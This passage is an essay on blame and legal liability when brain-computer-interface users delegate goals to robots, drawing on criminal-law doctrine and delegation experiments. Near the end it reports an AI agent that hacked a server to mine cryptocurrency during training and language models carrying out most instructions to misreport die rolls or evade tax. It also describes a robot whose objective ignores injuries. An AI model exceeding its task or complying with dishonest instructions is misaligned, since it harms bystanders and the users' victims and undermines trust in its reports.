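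To cover the robot, they suggest that lawmakers extend the definition to "mental acts that produce an effect in the external world". They rejected "willed physical movements" because it would leave out negligence. In Rainey's ham story, the user did not will the robot's movement through the queue. They also thought the phrase too broad, since the head of a multinational company, asleep in New York, could then be said to act through machines in factories worldwide.

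Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu also want a wider definition, but they start from the user's control over her brain. When people search for a word on the tip of their tongue, frontal areas of the brain are active whether or not they find it. They take this as evidence that people can use their brains voluntarily, even though memories also come to mind unprompted. This evidence seems weak, because it shows only that a deliberate mental search involves brain activity. Their argument from training is better. A user could not learn to produce the right neural pattern if she had no control over it, so producing the pattern is something she does.

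They also give the example of Rick, who can walk but drives a brain-controlled wheelchair for fun and injures someone. Many people would call this reckless, but if thinking a command were not an action, Rick would have done nothing and the criticism would make no sense.

Thompson (2021), in *Committing Crimes with BCIs*, looks instead for conduct that could satisfy the existing requirement of a guilty act. Drawing on work by Allan McCay, he considers the user's neural firings, her mental states and the electronic activity in the interface. To choose between them, he adapts two legal tests for causation. Under the "but-for" test, something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This test has trouble when two people each put a lethal dose in the same cup, because either dose alone would have killed the victim. Under the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set),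 a dose is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to cause the death, so both doses qualify.

Thompson concludes that the guilty act is either the neural activity or the electrical activity in the interface, depending on how well the interface is functionally integrated with the user. Presumably, better integration makes it easier to count the interface's activity as the user's. Unlike Steinert and colleagues, he locates the act in a physical event rather than a mental one. But a court might doubt that firing neurons are "a bodily movement". Causal tests also include too many events, since the robot would not have left without the designer's software either. Something other than causation, such as integration, has to explain why one of these events is the user's own conduct.

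Recognising BCI use as action could also give users rights. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* assumes that the law already holds users responsible for misconduct through a BCI. It argues that, if so, the law should also accept that users control the BCI when they use it to make decisions about their own lives.

### The interface as a complicated tool

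In *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, Rathkopf (2024) argues that, at least for moral culpability, people should judge actions through a BCI as they judge actions through ordinary but complex tools. He rejects as confused the natural idea that nobody can judge a user without first finding out whether the device decoded her intention correctly.

Suppose a user commands her robot to bring her phone, but the system selects the kettle and the robot spills boiling water on a visitor. If she were using an ordinary tool, we would ask what she was trying to do, what she knew about the tool and what precautions she could have taken. By that standard, she seems blameless if the robot had never made such a mistake. If it had confused the phone with the kettle all week and she used it with a visitor in reach, she is partly to blame. She is also partly to blame if the system read her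 correctly and she had asked for the kettle, knowing that the robot often spills things. In these cases, correct decoding does not by itself determine whether she is to blame, which supports Rathkopf.

The misreading does affect what the user did intentionally. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* gives the example of John, who flips a switch to turn on the light but turns on the heating instead. He flipped the switch intentionally but not the heating, which he turned on by mistake. Similarly, the user intentionally gave a command but did not intentionally send the robot for the kettle.

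Decoding also matters as evidence of what a user intended. When someone swings a hammer, onlookers can see roughly what she was trying to hit. But if a user says she asked for her phone and the system recorded "kettle", an investigator has to know how often the decoder makes that mistake before deciding whether to believe her. Rathkopf can accept this, because a decoder's accuracy can help to establish what she intended without being a further condition for blaming her.

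Steinert and colleagues resist calling a BCI just another tool. With an ordinary tool, the user's bodily movement can be separated from the tool's movement, whereas a BCI user makes no such bodily movement. This difference matters to a court that has to find a bodily movement, but it is hard to see why it should matter to moral blame, which is all that Rathkopf's claim covers.

A more serious problem with the tool model is that it assumes the user already has a purpose and picks an instrument for it. Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich note in *Neuro-ProsthEthics* that this does not fit every device people think with. It does not quite fit NOIR 2.0, which can suggest the goal itself.

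The scoping review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reports that some ethicists compare BCI users to drivers, and others to parents or dog owners. For goal control, a dog is a better comparison than a hammer because a dog, like the robot, works out its own movements. But we can hold an owner responsible for a dog's bite without treating the bite as the owner's own action.

### Trigger, goal or errand?

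Even if the user of a grocery robot performs an action by thinking a command, it is unclear how much of the errand counts as part of that action. *When Thinking is Doing* raises the question of whether the action is complete when the user triggers the device or includes what happens next. Triggering the device may be like switching on a black box. The paper also describes an imaginary car that does everything except steer, and expresses doubt that we could call the person's steering "driving" and judge that person as we judge a trained driver.

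A user who imagines moving her left hand to send a robot for ham has done more than imagine a movement, just as someone who signs a contract has done more than move a pen.

The robot's whole errand is too much to count as the user's action, even though we would happily say "she got ham" when it returns. Steinert and colleagues accept that a man who drives from Paris to Rome performs an action, though he makes most of the movements automatically. But he is in the car and can attend to any of those movements and change them, while the robot's user may be asleep when it reaches the deli counter. If the robot's path through the queue were part of her action, she would be acting while asleep, much like the company head in New York.

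Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu suggest that a delegated goal may be like a task given to an employee. If an assistant sent to buy ham runs people over, we don't usually say that his employer ran them over. But unlike the assistant, a robot can't be held responsible for what it did, so the comparison doesn't settle who should be held responsible when a robot causes the harm.

Most plausibly, the user's act is setting the goal, which she does by triggering the robot, and the rest of the errand is a consequence of that act. Similarly, someone who lights a bonfire and goes indoors has finished acting once the fire is burning, but he may still be to blame if it spreads to a neighbour's fence, depending on what he should have expected. Likewise, showing that the user acted does not show that she was at fault for what the robot did.

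On this answer, she acts when she gives the command. Steinert and colleagues warn that the timing could matter in law, for instance in deciding when an attempted crime begins, because a mental act may come well before its effect. If she learns while the robot is on its way that the shop is crowded and lets it carry on, her failure to recall it is a separate omission, and she can be responsible for that only if the designer gave her a way to stop the robot.

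### Does this put thoughts under the law?

Under an old maxim of Roman law, nobody may be punished for their thoughts. Steinert and colleagues worry that their own wider definition of an act would weaken this protection. In their example, which involves no BCI, someone has sexual thoughts about another person, who somehow knows of them and feels very uncomfortable. If the thinker could foresee this, the thoughts would be mental acts with an effect in the external world, and might even amount to an offence.

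Lawmakers could avoid this result by covering only mental acts that operate a device, but BCI users would still have less protection than other people. Miller, in *BCI-Mediated Behavior, Moral Luck, and Punishment*, points out that a user whose BCI mistakes an illegal plan for a command could face punishment, while someone without a BCI might never have carried out the same plan.

Steinert and colleagues answer part of the worry by requiring control. An image that pops into someone's head is not a mental act, so it would not count as an action even if the robot responded to it. They also want users to know in advance that they may be liable.

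Rainey's remark that these devices read the brain and not the mind suggests another answer. Suppose a user fires a weapon by imagining that she is moving her left hand. A law against firing it restricts her use of a machine, just as it restricts people who fire the weapon by hand. She may still imagine moving her hand whenever she likes, except when she knows that doing so will fire the weapon, and she may still think about killing.

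This works well when the command has nothing to do with the outcome, but less well when the user commands an outcome by imagining it, as the chess player does when he pictures a pawn moving. In that case, forbidding the user to produce the outcome comes close to forbidding her to picture it while connected. A separate start signal, such as the silent "Hey, Neuralink" in the company's prototype, helps because the user can picture what she likes until she gives the signal.

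Without such a signal, the user would have to monitor her own thoughts. Steinert and colleagues expect regular users to need new skills for this, and cite research on thought suppression suggesting that a duty not to think something would be hard to keep. Someone wearing an EEG cap can take it off to daydream, but a paralysed person who depends on an implant all day may not have that choice.

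## How does a careless goal differ from an intended harm?

Rainey's assassin robot and his grocery robot hurt people in much the same way. A user gives a command, the robot works out how to carry it out, and the robot's body does the damage. The assassin's user may be further removed from the harm than the grocery robot's user, since the assassin might spend weeks looking for its victim while she gets on with her life. Yet Rainey compares sending it out to killing the rival with one's own hands, which seems right. So if the grocery robot's user is less to blame, the reason can't be that she caused the harm less directly.

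### What the plan needed

A better test is whether the user's plan would have failed if nobody had been hurt. The plan for the assassin robot fails if the rival is unharmed. The grocery robot's user would still get everything she wanted if the robot waited its turn and brought home the ham, so the injuries at the deli counter are a side effect of her plan and not something it needed.

The test covers the means as well as the final goal. Suppose there is one packet of ham left and a customer is about to take it, so the user tells her robot to break his arm and get there first. All she wants in the end is ham, but her plan depends on hurting him. This is true even if she would have been delighted had he changed his mind and walked away, because his leaving would have been luck and not part of her plan.

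A user who tells the robot to push past people is harder to classify. She intends the pushing because her plan depends on it, and pushing strangers is wrong in itself. But if an elderly man falls and breaks his hip, the fracture is a side effect, though a very predictable one.

Some side effects are nearly as bad as intended harms. Someone who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo might be content for the passengers to survive, but nobody would call him careless. Lawyers sometimes say that he intends the deaths "obliquely", or indirectly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that Jeremy Bentham described this kind of intent. So what a user foresaw matters even when she did not intend the harm in the strict sense.

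### Why the robot does not take over the blame

If the user had hired a human killer, both would be to blame, but a robot cannot share the blame. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that present-day robots do not set their own goals, have no conscience and could not understand punishment, though they allow that future robots might be different. This might leave a gap in responsibility between the user and the victim. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's autonomous decisions obscure the intent of the person behind it, while the system has no guilty mind of its own.

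Courts dealt with a similar problem long before robots existed. An innocent agent is someone who carries out another person's crime without being responsible for it, for instance because they are a small child or do not know what they are doing. Alldridge (1990), in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency*, describes an English case of 1575 in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, and a later textbook describes his wife as his innocent agent.

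In an 1840 case, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and put it away, but the nurse's young son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder, although the poison reached the baby by a route she had not planned. By the same reasoning, the user of an assassin robot is still to blame even if the robot chose its own route to the victim.

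*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) applies the idea to machines. An owner who orders a dog to attack somebody is liable for the attack, and a court could similarly treat an AI program as the innocent agent of its user or programmer. Gless and colleagues argue more simply that someone who intentionally or knowingly programs a robot to harm a person is using a tool, however intelligent the robot is.

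The simpler account is probably better for robots. Alldridge argues that English judges developed innocent agency to get around an old rule, under which nobody could be an accessory to a crime unless a court could convict someone else of committing it. If the person who did the deed was a child or did not know what was happening, the planner could escape conviction unless the judges treated the planner as the one who did it. Alldridge would rather convict planners as accessories to a wrongful act, even if the person who performed it has an excuse. But this solution requires a go-between who can act wrongfully, and it is doubtful that a robot can, whereas treating the robot as a tool does not require it to act at all.

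Some crimes cannot be committed through another person. *§ 30.03 Accomplice Liability*, a section of an American legal treatise, gives the example of perjury. If someone tricks a witness into giving false evidence, it seems odd to say that the trickster, who never took an oath, has committed perjury. Killing and injuring can be done through another person, because what matters is the harm to the victim.

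The doctrine of innocent agency treats the robot's act as the user's, but it does not attribute to her a state of mind she never had. Saunders presumably meant to kill his wife and killed his child by mistake, so he intended to kill somebody. The user who sends a robot for ham has no such intention, so we need to know how serious her fault was.

### Five versions of the same accident

The *Model Penal Code* distinguishes four grades of fault, which run from most to least culpable, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. A person causes a harm purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to result. They cause it recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Recklessness and negligence also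 require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, and a person who is not even negligent is not at fault.

The deli accident can fall under any grade. In each version below, the user gives the same command for ham at six in the evening, and the robot drives through the same queue.

| Grade | What the user knew |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The robot drives through anyone in its way, and her rival is in the queue. She sends it because of this. |
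| Knowledge | The robot drives through anyone in its way, and the queue is long. She would rather nobody got hurt, but she wants ham. |
| Recklessness | The robot has twice knocked over visitors in her kitchen, and the shop may be busy. She takes the chance. |
| Negligence | She gave it no thought. The designer's instructions, which she never opened, warn against using the robot in crowds. |
| No fault | The designer approved the robot for busy shops, and it has shopped safely hundreds of times. She had no way of knowing that an overnight update had introduced a fault. |

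Only the first version also changes what the user wants. The user in the second version has almost the same information as the user in the first, but her plan would have succeeded without the injuries. Still, she accepts that people will almost certainly get hurt so that she can have her supper. Most of us would judge her much more like the assassin's user than like the user who didn't read the instructions.

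A user might also admit that she knew of the danger but say she was sure nothing would happen. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains that some legal systems call this conscious negligence, where a person foresees a harm but believes, "indeed almost hopes", that it will not occur. Under the American definitions she may well count as reckless, because she knew of the risk and went ahead. It would matter whether she was confident for a good reason, such as a mechanic's report that the fault had been repaired, or just because she was hungry.

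A user might instead stop reading the robot's collision log because she suspects she wouldn't like what it contains. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes this as wilful blindness and notes that it can bring a more severe penalty than innocent ignorance. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. A court could therefore treat her as knowing that the robot is faulty. This would not show that she knew it would injure somebody that evening, because the Code requires practical certainty for knowledge of a result.

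A small risk can become a near certainty if she takes it often enough. Suppose each errand has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, independently of the others. The chance of at least one injury in *n* errands is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 95 percent for 3,000 errands. A user with the large fleet of robots that Rainey imagines could reach that number within weeks. It would be strange to say that she injures the eventual victim knowingly, just as we don't say this of a construction company that expects an accident somewhere over many years of building. But she can't defend herself by considering each errand separately and pointing out how small its risk was. She has adopted a policy of sending out robots, and she should judge the risk of the policy as a whole.

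Whether a user is justified in taking a risk depends partly on her purpose. If she sends the robot for insulin because someone will otherwise fall dangerously ill, she may be justified in taking a risk that would be outrageous if she only wanted ham. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the purpose of the conduct matters as well as the danger.

Gless and colleagues give a similar example of causing harm without fault. A woman sets off an explosion by touching a wire that is invisibly connected to an explosive. She is not at fault if she had no reason to suspect the connection. They do not extend this excuse to people who release something they know to be unpredictable. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out cannot defend himself by saying that nobody can control tigers, because that was the reason not to let it out. So "I couldn't have known what it would do" is a good excuse if a tested robot had a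 hidden fault, but a poor one if the user knew the robot was erratic.

### How a goal can be met and still go wrong

The grocery robot could get ham by waiting in the queue, trying another shop, ordering a delivery or driving through the customers. The user would be happy with some of these ways and horrified by others. She wants the robot to get ham in a way that respects every limit she cares about, but if it has only the goal to go on, it may choose any way that gets ham. An incomplete goal causes harm when the robot picks a way that achieves the goal but breaks one of those limits.

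This could seem like bad luck, since most ways of buying ham injure nobody. But a robot does not normally choose among them at random. Its software might look for the quickest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that waiting takes 10 minutes and hurts nobody, while driving through the queue takes 1 minute and injures 40 people. The designer has the robot choose the way with the lowest cost, where

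cost = minutes taken + *w* × expected number of injuries

and *w* is how many minutes of delay the software treats as equal to one injury. If the designer left injuries out, *w* is 0. Waiting then costs 10 and driving through costs 1, so the robot drives through. It has nothing against the customers, but their injuries make no difference to the calculation.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that when people leave something they care about out of an objective, an AI system will often push that thing to "an extreme value". In the example, the number of injuries is extreme because harming people saves time and carries no penalty.

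Including injuries helps, but it is hard to choose the right number for them. Any *w* above 0.225 makes the robot wait rather than knock down 40 people. But suppose it could also squeeze past a man with a walking stick, which would take 5 minutes and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of knocking him over. It would do this unless *w* were at least 5,000, so that one injury counted as much as about three and a half days of waiting. A strict limit, such as never touching anyone, avoids having to weigh injuries against time, but a robot that refused any risk of touching someone could not enter a busy shop.

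Some goals cannot be achieved safely. If the user wants the ham within two minutes and the queue takes ten, the robot may only be able to get it in time by pushing through. In that case, she did more than forget to tell the robot not to push, because her deadline could not be met any other way. Her fault then depends on whether she knew how long the queue was.

Stating more limits does not prevent faulty execution. Gless and colleagues mention a woman in South Korea who was napping on the floor when her robot vacuum cleaner sucked up her hair, apparently because it mistook it for dust. Adding "but don't hurt anyone" to the goal would not have helped, because the robot did not recognise that there was anyone to hurt. A more complete goal also would not help with a machine that does something unrelated to its task. Krook describes an AI agent made by Alibaba that hacked a server to mine cryptocurrency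 during training, although this was neither requested nor required for its task. A grocery robot that did the same would be faulty even if its user had stated her goal perfectly.

### Which limits does the user have to state?

Nobody who delegates a goal could list every limit on how to pursue it. If you ask a friend to pick up some prosciutto, you don't add that he should pay for it, that it should be fit to eat, or that he shouldn't run anyone over. If he did run someone over, saying "you never told me not to" would not shift any blame to you. Limits that protect other people's safety and property apply to everyone, whatever errand they are on, so people normally take them for granted.

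Users of a robot also seem entitled to take default constraints for granted, at least at first. Gless and colleagues argue that the makers of a self-driving car can, and must, program it not to run over pedestrians, even though its goal is to reach a destination quickly. A passenger who gives it an address does not have to add that it should avoid pedestrians. If the grocery robot's designer sold it for use in shops, the instruction "get some prosciutto" should not need to mention the other customers' safety, because avoiding them should be a default constraint.

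She does have to state limits that depend on something only she knows. Suppose she is buying the ham for a guest with a severe nut allergy. A robot told only to get cured meat might choose a sausage with pistachios, and neither the robot nor its designer could have known the danger. She should also warn the robot about unusual dangers along the way. If a neighbour has told her that children are racing soapbox carts down the hill beside the shop, she should tell the robot to take another route or wait until they have finished. Both limits protect someone's safety, and she is the person who could have supplied them.

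Other limits only help her get what she wants. If she forgets to set a maximum price and the robot comes back with ham at €90 a kilo, she may regret her choice of words, but she has wronged nobody. So she is at fault for an incomplete goal only if she owed the missing limit to somebody else.

The assumptions a user may make about the robot change as she learns more about it. If it rolls over her foot while fetching a cup, she has reason to doubt that it reliably avoids people and can no longer take that limit for granted, just as you would stop assuming that a friend drives safely after he told you he likes to text at the wheel. Telling the robot to avoid people may not be enough, since it may be unable to do so. In that case, she should not send it into a crowd.

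Sometimes a user has no way to state the limit. The person in the NOIR 2.0 trial could select an object, a skill and a place, but couldn't use these to express "wait if someone is in the way". A user who can silently dictate a whole sentence could add the warning about the soapbox race in a few seconds. It would be unfair to blame both users equally for leaving it out. But if the first user knows about the race, she can still decide not to send the robot, and she might be at fault for sending it anyway.

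### Is the user to blame for poor neural activity?

Rainey thinks that the user in his story deserves blame and some "negative consequences". In his view, the thought of prosciutto was harmless, and the user's fault was producing "non-optimally instrumental neural patterns", meaning neural activity that did not control the robot well enough to avoid the other customers. He compares this to inattentive driving, which can lead to points on a licence, a road safety course, loss of the licence or even prison.

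This suits process control. A user might steer the robot through the shop by imagining movements of her left and right hands. If she starts daydreaming and the robot drifts into a customer, her neural activity was too poor to steer it, and it makes sense to blame her. Blaming her for any "non-optimal" activity would be too strict, since no driver steers perfectly either, but Rainey could easily replace that standard with one of reasonable care.

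Under goal control, an accident can happen even when the neural signal is perfect. If the decoder correctly reads "ham", the user has operated the interface as well as anyone could. More training would not have protected the customers, because a more skilled user would have sent the robot into the queue more reliably. The user gave the robot a goal without a limit, and that has little to do with her brain. She would have made the same mistake if she had typed "get some prosciutto" and the robot had driven through the same queue.

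Rainey might reply that a good neural pattern would have included the missing limit, since he introduces the case as one of "sloppily framing the goal" and blames the accident on insufficient foresight. But the user could include the limit only if the interface has a pattern for it. If it does and she leaves it out, it still seems more accurate to say that she gave the wrong command than that she gave the right command badly. The distinction matters in practice because users can correct poor neural control by practising with the interface, but to correct poor foresight they need to think about who might be in the shop.

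Intention is only one kind of criminal fault, so Rainey is also mistaken when he writes that the user lacks a guilty mind because he did not intend to harm anyone. Gless and colleagues explain that under German law a person can be guilty of negligently injuring someone if they could have foreseen the injury and did not take the care needed to avoid it. The inattentive driver in Rainey's own comparison likewise goes to prison without having intended to hit anybody.

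The difference depends partly on what counts as a guilty mind. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, English and American law are divided on whether negligence does, because a negligent person is typically unaware of the risk. *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) quotes Susan Pilcher, who describes a person with a guilty mind as someone who consciously made a choice for which others could justly blame them, whether or not they realised it was wrong. Deciding to send an untested robot into a crowd might well be such a choice. Counting recklessness as a guilty mind is much less controversial, since a reckless user knows about the danger.

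The correction doesn't mean that a court would convict every careless user. Criminal law usually punishes negligence only if it is gross and a statute expressly makes it an offence. Under the *Model Penal Code*, if an offence's definition specifies no grade of fault, the prosecution has to show at least recklessness. Rainey's story gives too little detail about what the user knew to settle his grade of fault. "Insufficient foresight" suggests negligence, but if the robot had already hit people on earlier errands, he was probably reckless.

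Krook makes a similar mistake. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to do the physical work. Krook concludes that the user is not liable because the user did not intend the crime. This is true for crimes that require intent, but it doesn't follow for crimes that require only recklessness or negligence, and Krook proposes elsewhere in the paper that users should answer for recklessness too. An absence of intent may also be hard to establish, because a user who asks for lots of money and doesn't care how she gets it may have chosen those words deliberately.

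### Vague on purpose

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine can cheat for them without being told exactly what to do. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen.

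In one study, the team randomly assigned 597 people to four ways of reporting. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others wrote rules telling a machine what number to report for each possible roll. A third group trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of examples, which showed honest reports, occasional cheating or constant cheating. The rest set a seven-position dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, with 801 people, those in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar.

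| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Writing explicit rules | about 75% |
| Choosing training examples | about 50% |
| Setting a goal on the dial | about 15% |

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant had to write a rule such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". With the dial, they could set profit as the goal and let the machine misreport the rolls. Köbis and colleagues suggest that this makes cheating morally easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. Explicit rules also led to more cheating than reporting in person, which the team had not expected. So vagueness is probably not the whole explanation, and some people may find it easier to cheat whenever a machine does the reporting.

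The 15 percent is less dramatic than it looks, because only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest. People who set the dial at random would have been honest about 14 percent of the time, and anyone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. The team found the same pattern when it compared the numbers reported, but random settings would raise those too. Still, participants had seen an explanation of the dial, and the result held when the team relabelled the ends of the dial to refer only to how much the machine should prioritise profit. Confusion therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

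Vague instructions in ordinary language had a weaker effect. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human or a machine, then classified about 25 percent of their own instructions as asking for some cheating. That share was close to the rate with explicit rules and did not differ clearly between instructions for machines and for humans. But some participants used the freedom that language gave them. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

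The test from the deli case gives a different result for the dial. Someone who turns it to "maximize profit" because she expects the machine to lie has a plan that fails if the machine is honest, since she then earns no more than she should. She intends the lying even though she never asked for it. The plan of Rainey's user, by contrast, would have worked perfectly if the robot had waited in line. The wording of a vague command may therefore not reveal whether the user intended the wrong. If Rainey's user had said "get to the front, I don't care how", an investigator would want to know what she expected the robot to do.

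The experiments also suggest that a machine is less likely than a person to refuse. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, even when refusing cost them money. The language models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60 to 95 percent across the die task and a tax-evasion task. Newer models have since replaced them and may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the participant's instructions reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty. This fits the analysis of incomplete goals, because "do not misreport any roll" rules out particular ways of making money, while "be honest" leaves more to interpretation.

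Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation improved behavior in a game where players have to contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. The result may differ from the die-roll findings because a player gains by cheating on a die roll, while letting the fund fail can hurt everyone.

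The participants in the study by Köbis and colleagues were Americans taking part online for small sums. None of them used a brain interface or risked injuring anyone, and someone who will turn a dial to earn a few extra cents might never accept a risk to a stranger's life. Participants with the dial could also have set it to accuracy, so those who didn't had turned down an honest option, which most brain-controlled robots don't offer in the same way. If a BCI user can select only "ham", she has not turned down a safer command, and the vagueness of her goal is no evidence that she wanted to avoid knowing how the robot would get the ham.

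## How much care must the user take?

Someone who injures a bystander with a brain-controlled wheelchair might say in her defence that she had poor control over it. The bystander could reply that she knew this when she set out. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu describe this tension in *When Thinking is Doing*. Limited control seems to make users less responsible for what their devices do. But users can predict this limitation, so they also seem more responsible for using the devices anyway, and in extreme cases reckless.

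The paper lists four limits on the user's control. A BCI is difficult and slow to master. It may respond to involuntary brain activity. The user's control is always partial, because the device's own processing helps determine the output. And she can't always predict the outcome.

How much each limit matters depends on the device. *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities* argues that current speech devices are unlikely to voice a stray thought, because they rely on neural signals that accompany an effort to move the vocal apparatus. Being slow to master the controls matters less with a goal-controlled grocery robot than with a wheelchair, because the robot steers itself. Unpredictable outcomes matter more, because the user isn't there to see them coming.

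Partial control is also ordinary. Kiel-Chisholm (2024), in *Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence*, cites Gerd Grübler's argument that people can be responsible for an event without controlling every detail of it. A cook can't control where hot oil spits, but he can be to blame for leaving the pan on a high flame next to a toddler.

### Trained and untrained drivers

Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu compare BCI users to drivers. A trained driver who brakes too late on a wet road has failed to use knowledge she had, so we can criticise the details of her driving, such as her choice of gear. Someone who has never had a lesson doesn't know what the gears are for, so it makes little sense to criticise him for being in the wrong one. But he knows he has never had a lesson, so we can blame him for driving at all.

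They suggest that a BCI user may be more like the untrained driver. In training she learns to trigger the device, and she may get it to do what she wants without knowing how it works. That ignorance can't be the whole problem since, as they acknowledge, a highly skilled driver may know nothing about engines. It seems more important that a driver can correct a mistake with brakes, gears and a steering wheel, whereas the user of a robot may have little more than a command to start.

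The comparison is imperfect because an untrained driver can take lessons and pass a test, while a BCI user who has practised for years still has only partial control. If it were always wrong to operate a machine without full control, nobody could use a BCI near other people, and someone who depends on a brain-controlled wheelchair would have to stay at home. So a user isn't to blame just because she knew her control was imperfect. Blame must also depend on how imperfect her control was and what could go wrong.

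### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Philosophers use the term "tracing" for blaming someone for a harm they could not control when it happened, on the grounds that their earlier choice led to it. Clausen, Fetz and colleagues (2017, *Science*) give the example of a driver who injures someone during an epileptic seizure. He can't control the car at that point, but he is responsible for the injury if he knowingly failed to take his medication properly.

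They apply the same reasoning to brain-controlled robots, with two conditions. When the user made the earlier choice, it must have been reasonably foreseeable that using the device in those circumstances would cause harm. She must also have had cognitive control over the choice.

Tracing removes much of the tension, because poor control and knowledge of poor control matter at different times. Poor control may excuse a user for what her robot did at the deli counter at six o'clock, but not for sending it there at half past five, when it was entirely up to her whether the robot left the house.

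Clausen and colleagues also think that using a semi-autonomous robot to pick up a baby could be negligent if the robot is unpredictable or hard to control, even if using the same robot for less risky jobs would be fine. The Wyss Center's *Who is responsible if a brain-controlled robot drops a baby?*, a statement about the article, specifies that the robot has no reliable control or override. Suppose a father uses such a robot and it drops his child. He could do nothing once the arm began to slip, so his mistake was choosing that robot for that job. Nobody would have blamed him if it had dropped a cushion, though his control would have been just as poor.

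An investigator applying tracing to the deli accident would work backwards from six, when the user was asleep, to half past five, when she sent the robot out, and then to March, when she skipped the training session on crowded places. Each of these choices has to meet both conditions, and foreseeability is harder to show for earlier choices. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reports that ethicists have asked whether choosing to get a BCI makes the user responsible for everything it does. Tracing doesn't support such a broad claim, because someone who gets an implant so that she can talk to her children can't fairly be expected to foresee an injury at a deli counter years later.

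Users may become able to foresee more failures. In *Cognitive Bioprediction and Moral Responsibility*, Prince, Walvisch and colleagues (2026) argue that medical tools that forecast a loss of cognitive capacity can affect both what a person is able to know and what they are able to control. A BCI could give its user a similar warning. Li and colleagues expect users to need a brief calibration every day. If one morning's calibration shows that the decoder often confuses "stop" with "go", the user has a new reason to keep the robot at home. If she sends it out anyway, an investigator could trace an accident to that decision.

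### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Tracing identifies which choice to examine, but not whether that choice was careless. INTERFACES, an international research project on BCIs, summarises a legal analysis by Bublitz, Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018). They conclude that users can be negligent or reckless simply by deploying a machine that "may foreseeably produce unforeseeable consequences". Taken literally, this would make every dog owner negligent or reckless, since any dog might do something its owner could not have predicted.

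The American judge Learned Hand proposed a more discriminating test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. He reasoned that a person owes a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. P × L is the expected loss.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An injury counts as a loss of 200,000, and supervising the robot takes time and effort worth 20 a trip. In a crowded shop, the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone. The expected loss is 200, ten times the burden of supervising, so the user should supervise. When the same robot fetches a cup from an empty kitchen, the risk is 1 in 1,000,000 and the expected loss is 0.2, so she need not supervise. She should supervise whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000.

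This calculation assumes that supervision prevents every injury. If she could stop the robot in time in nine cases out of ten, supervision in the crowded shop would be worth 180, which is still a lot. But if the robot has no reliable override, watching it achieves nothing, and the only useful precaution is not to send it. If going without ham is a loss of 15 to her, that is much less than 200, so she should leave the robot at home.

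The test gives the same answer in the baby case, where the possible harm is terrible and the father could usually wait for help. But if the baby were rolling towards the edge of a bed and nobody else were at home, the burden of not using the robot would be enormous, and he might be right to try.

A user will seldom know P, and she can learn little about it from her own experience. A robot with a 1 in 1,000 risk of hurting someone on each trip needs supervision, yet it has about a 61 percent chance of completing 500 trips without hurting anyone. She would learn more from near misses and small bumps, because they happen more often. She also needs to know what the designer found in testing, and it would be unfair to blame her for misjudging a risk that the designer had measured and kept from her.

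Sending out more robots than she can watch doesn't excuse her from supervising them. If she sends 50 to crowded shops at once, she can't supervise them all, but she chose to send that many, and the expected loss is now 10,000.

A drawback of Hand's formula is that it puts a price on a stranger's broken hip and weighs it against the user's convenience, as if the same person bore both. Courts don't have to do the arithmetic. Kiel-Chisholm explains that under Australian statutes, judges must consider the probability of harm, its likely seriousness, the burden of precautions and the social utility of the activity, but need not multiply anything. The formula still helps explain why the same robot can require constant attention in one place and none in another.

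### Necessary Nina and Recreational Rick

*When Thinking is Doing* compares two hypothetical wheelchair users, Nina and Rick. Nina has a significant physical disability and relies on her wheelchair for everyday life, while Rick can walk and drives a brain-controlled wheelchair for fun. If each accidentally drives into a bystander, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu consider Rick more to blame, because he didn't need to take the risk.

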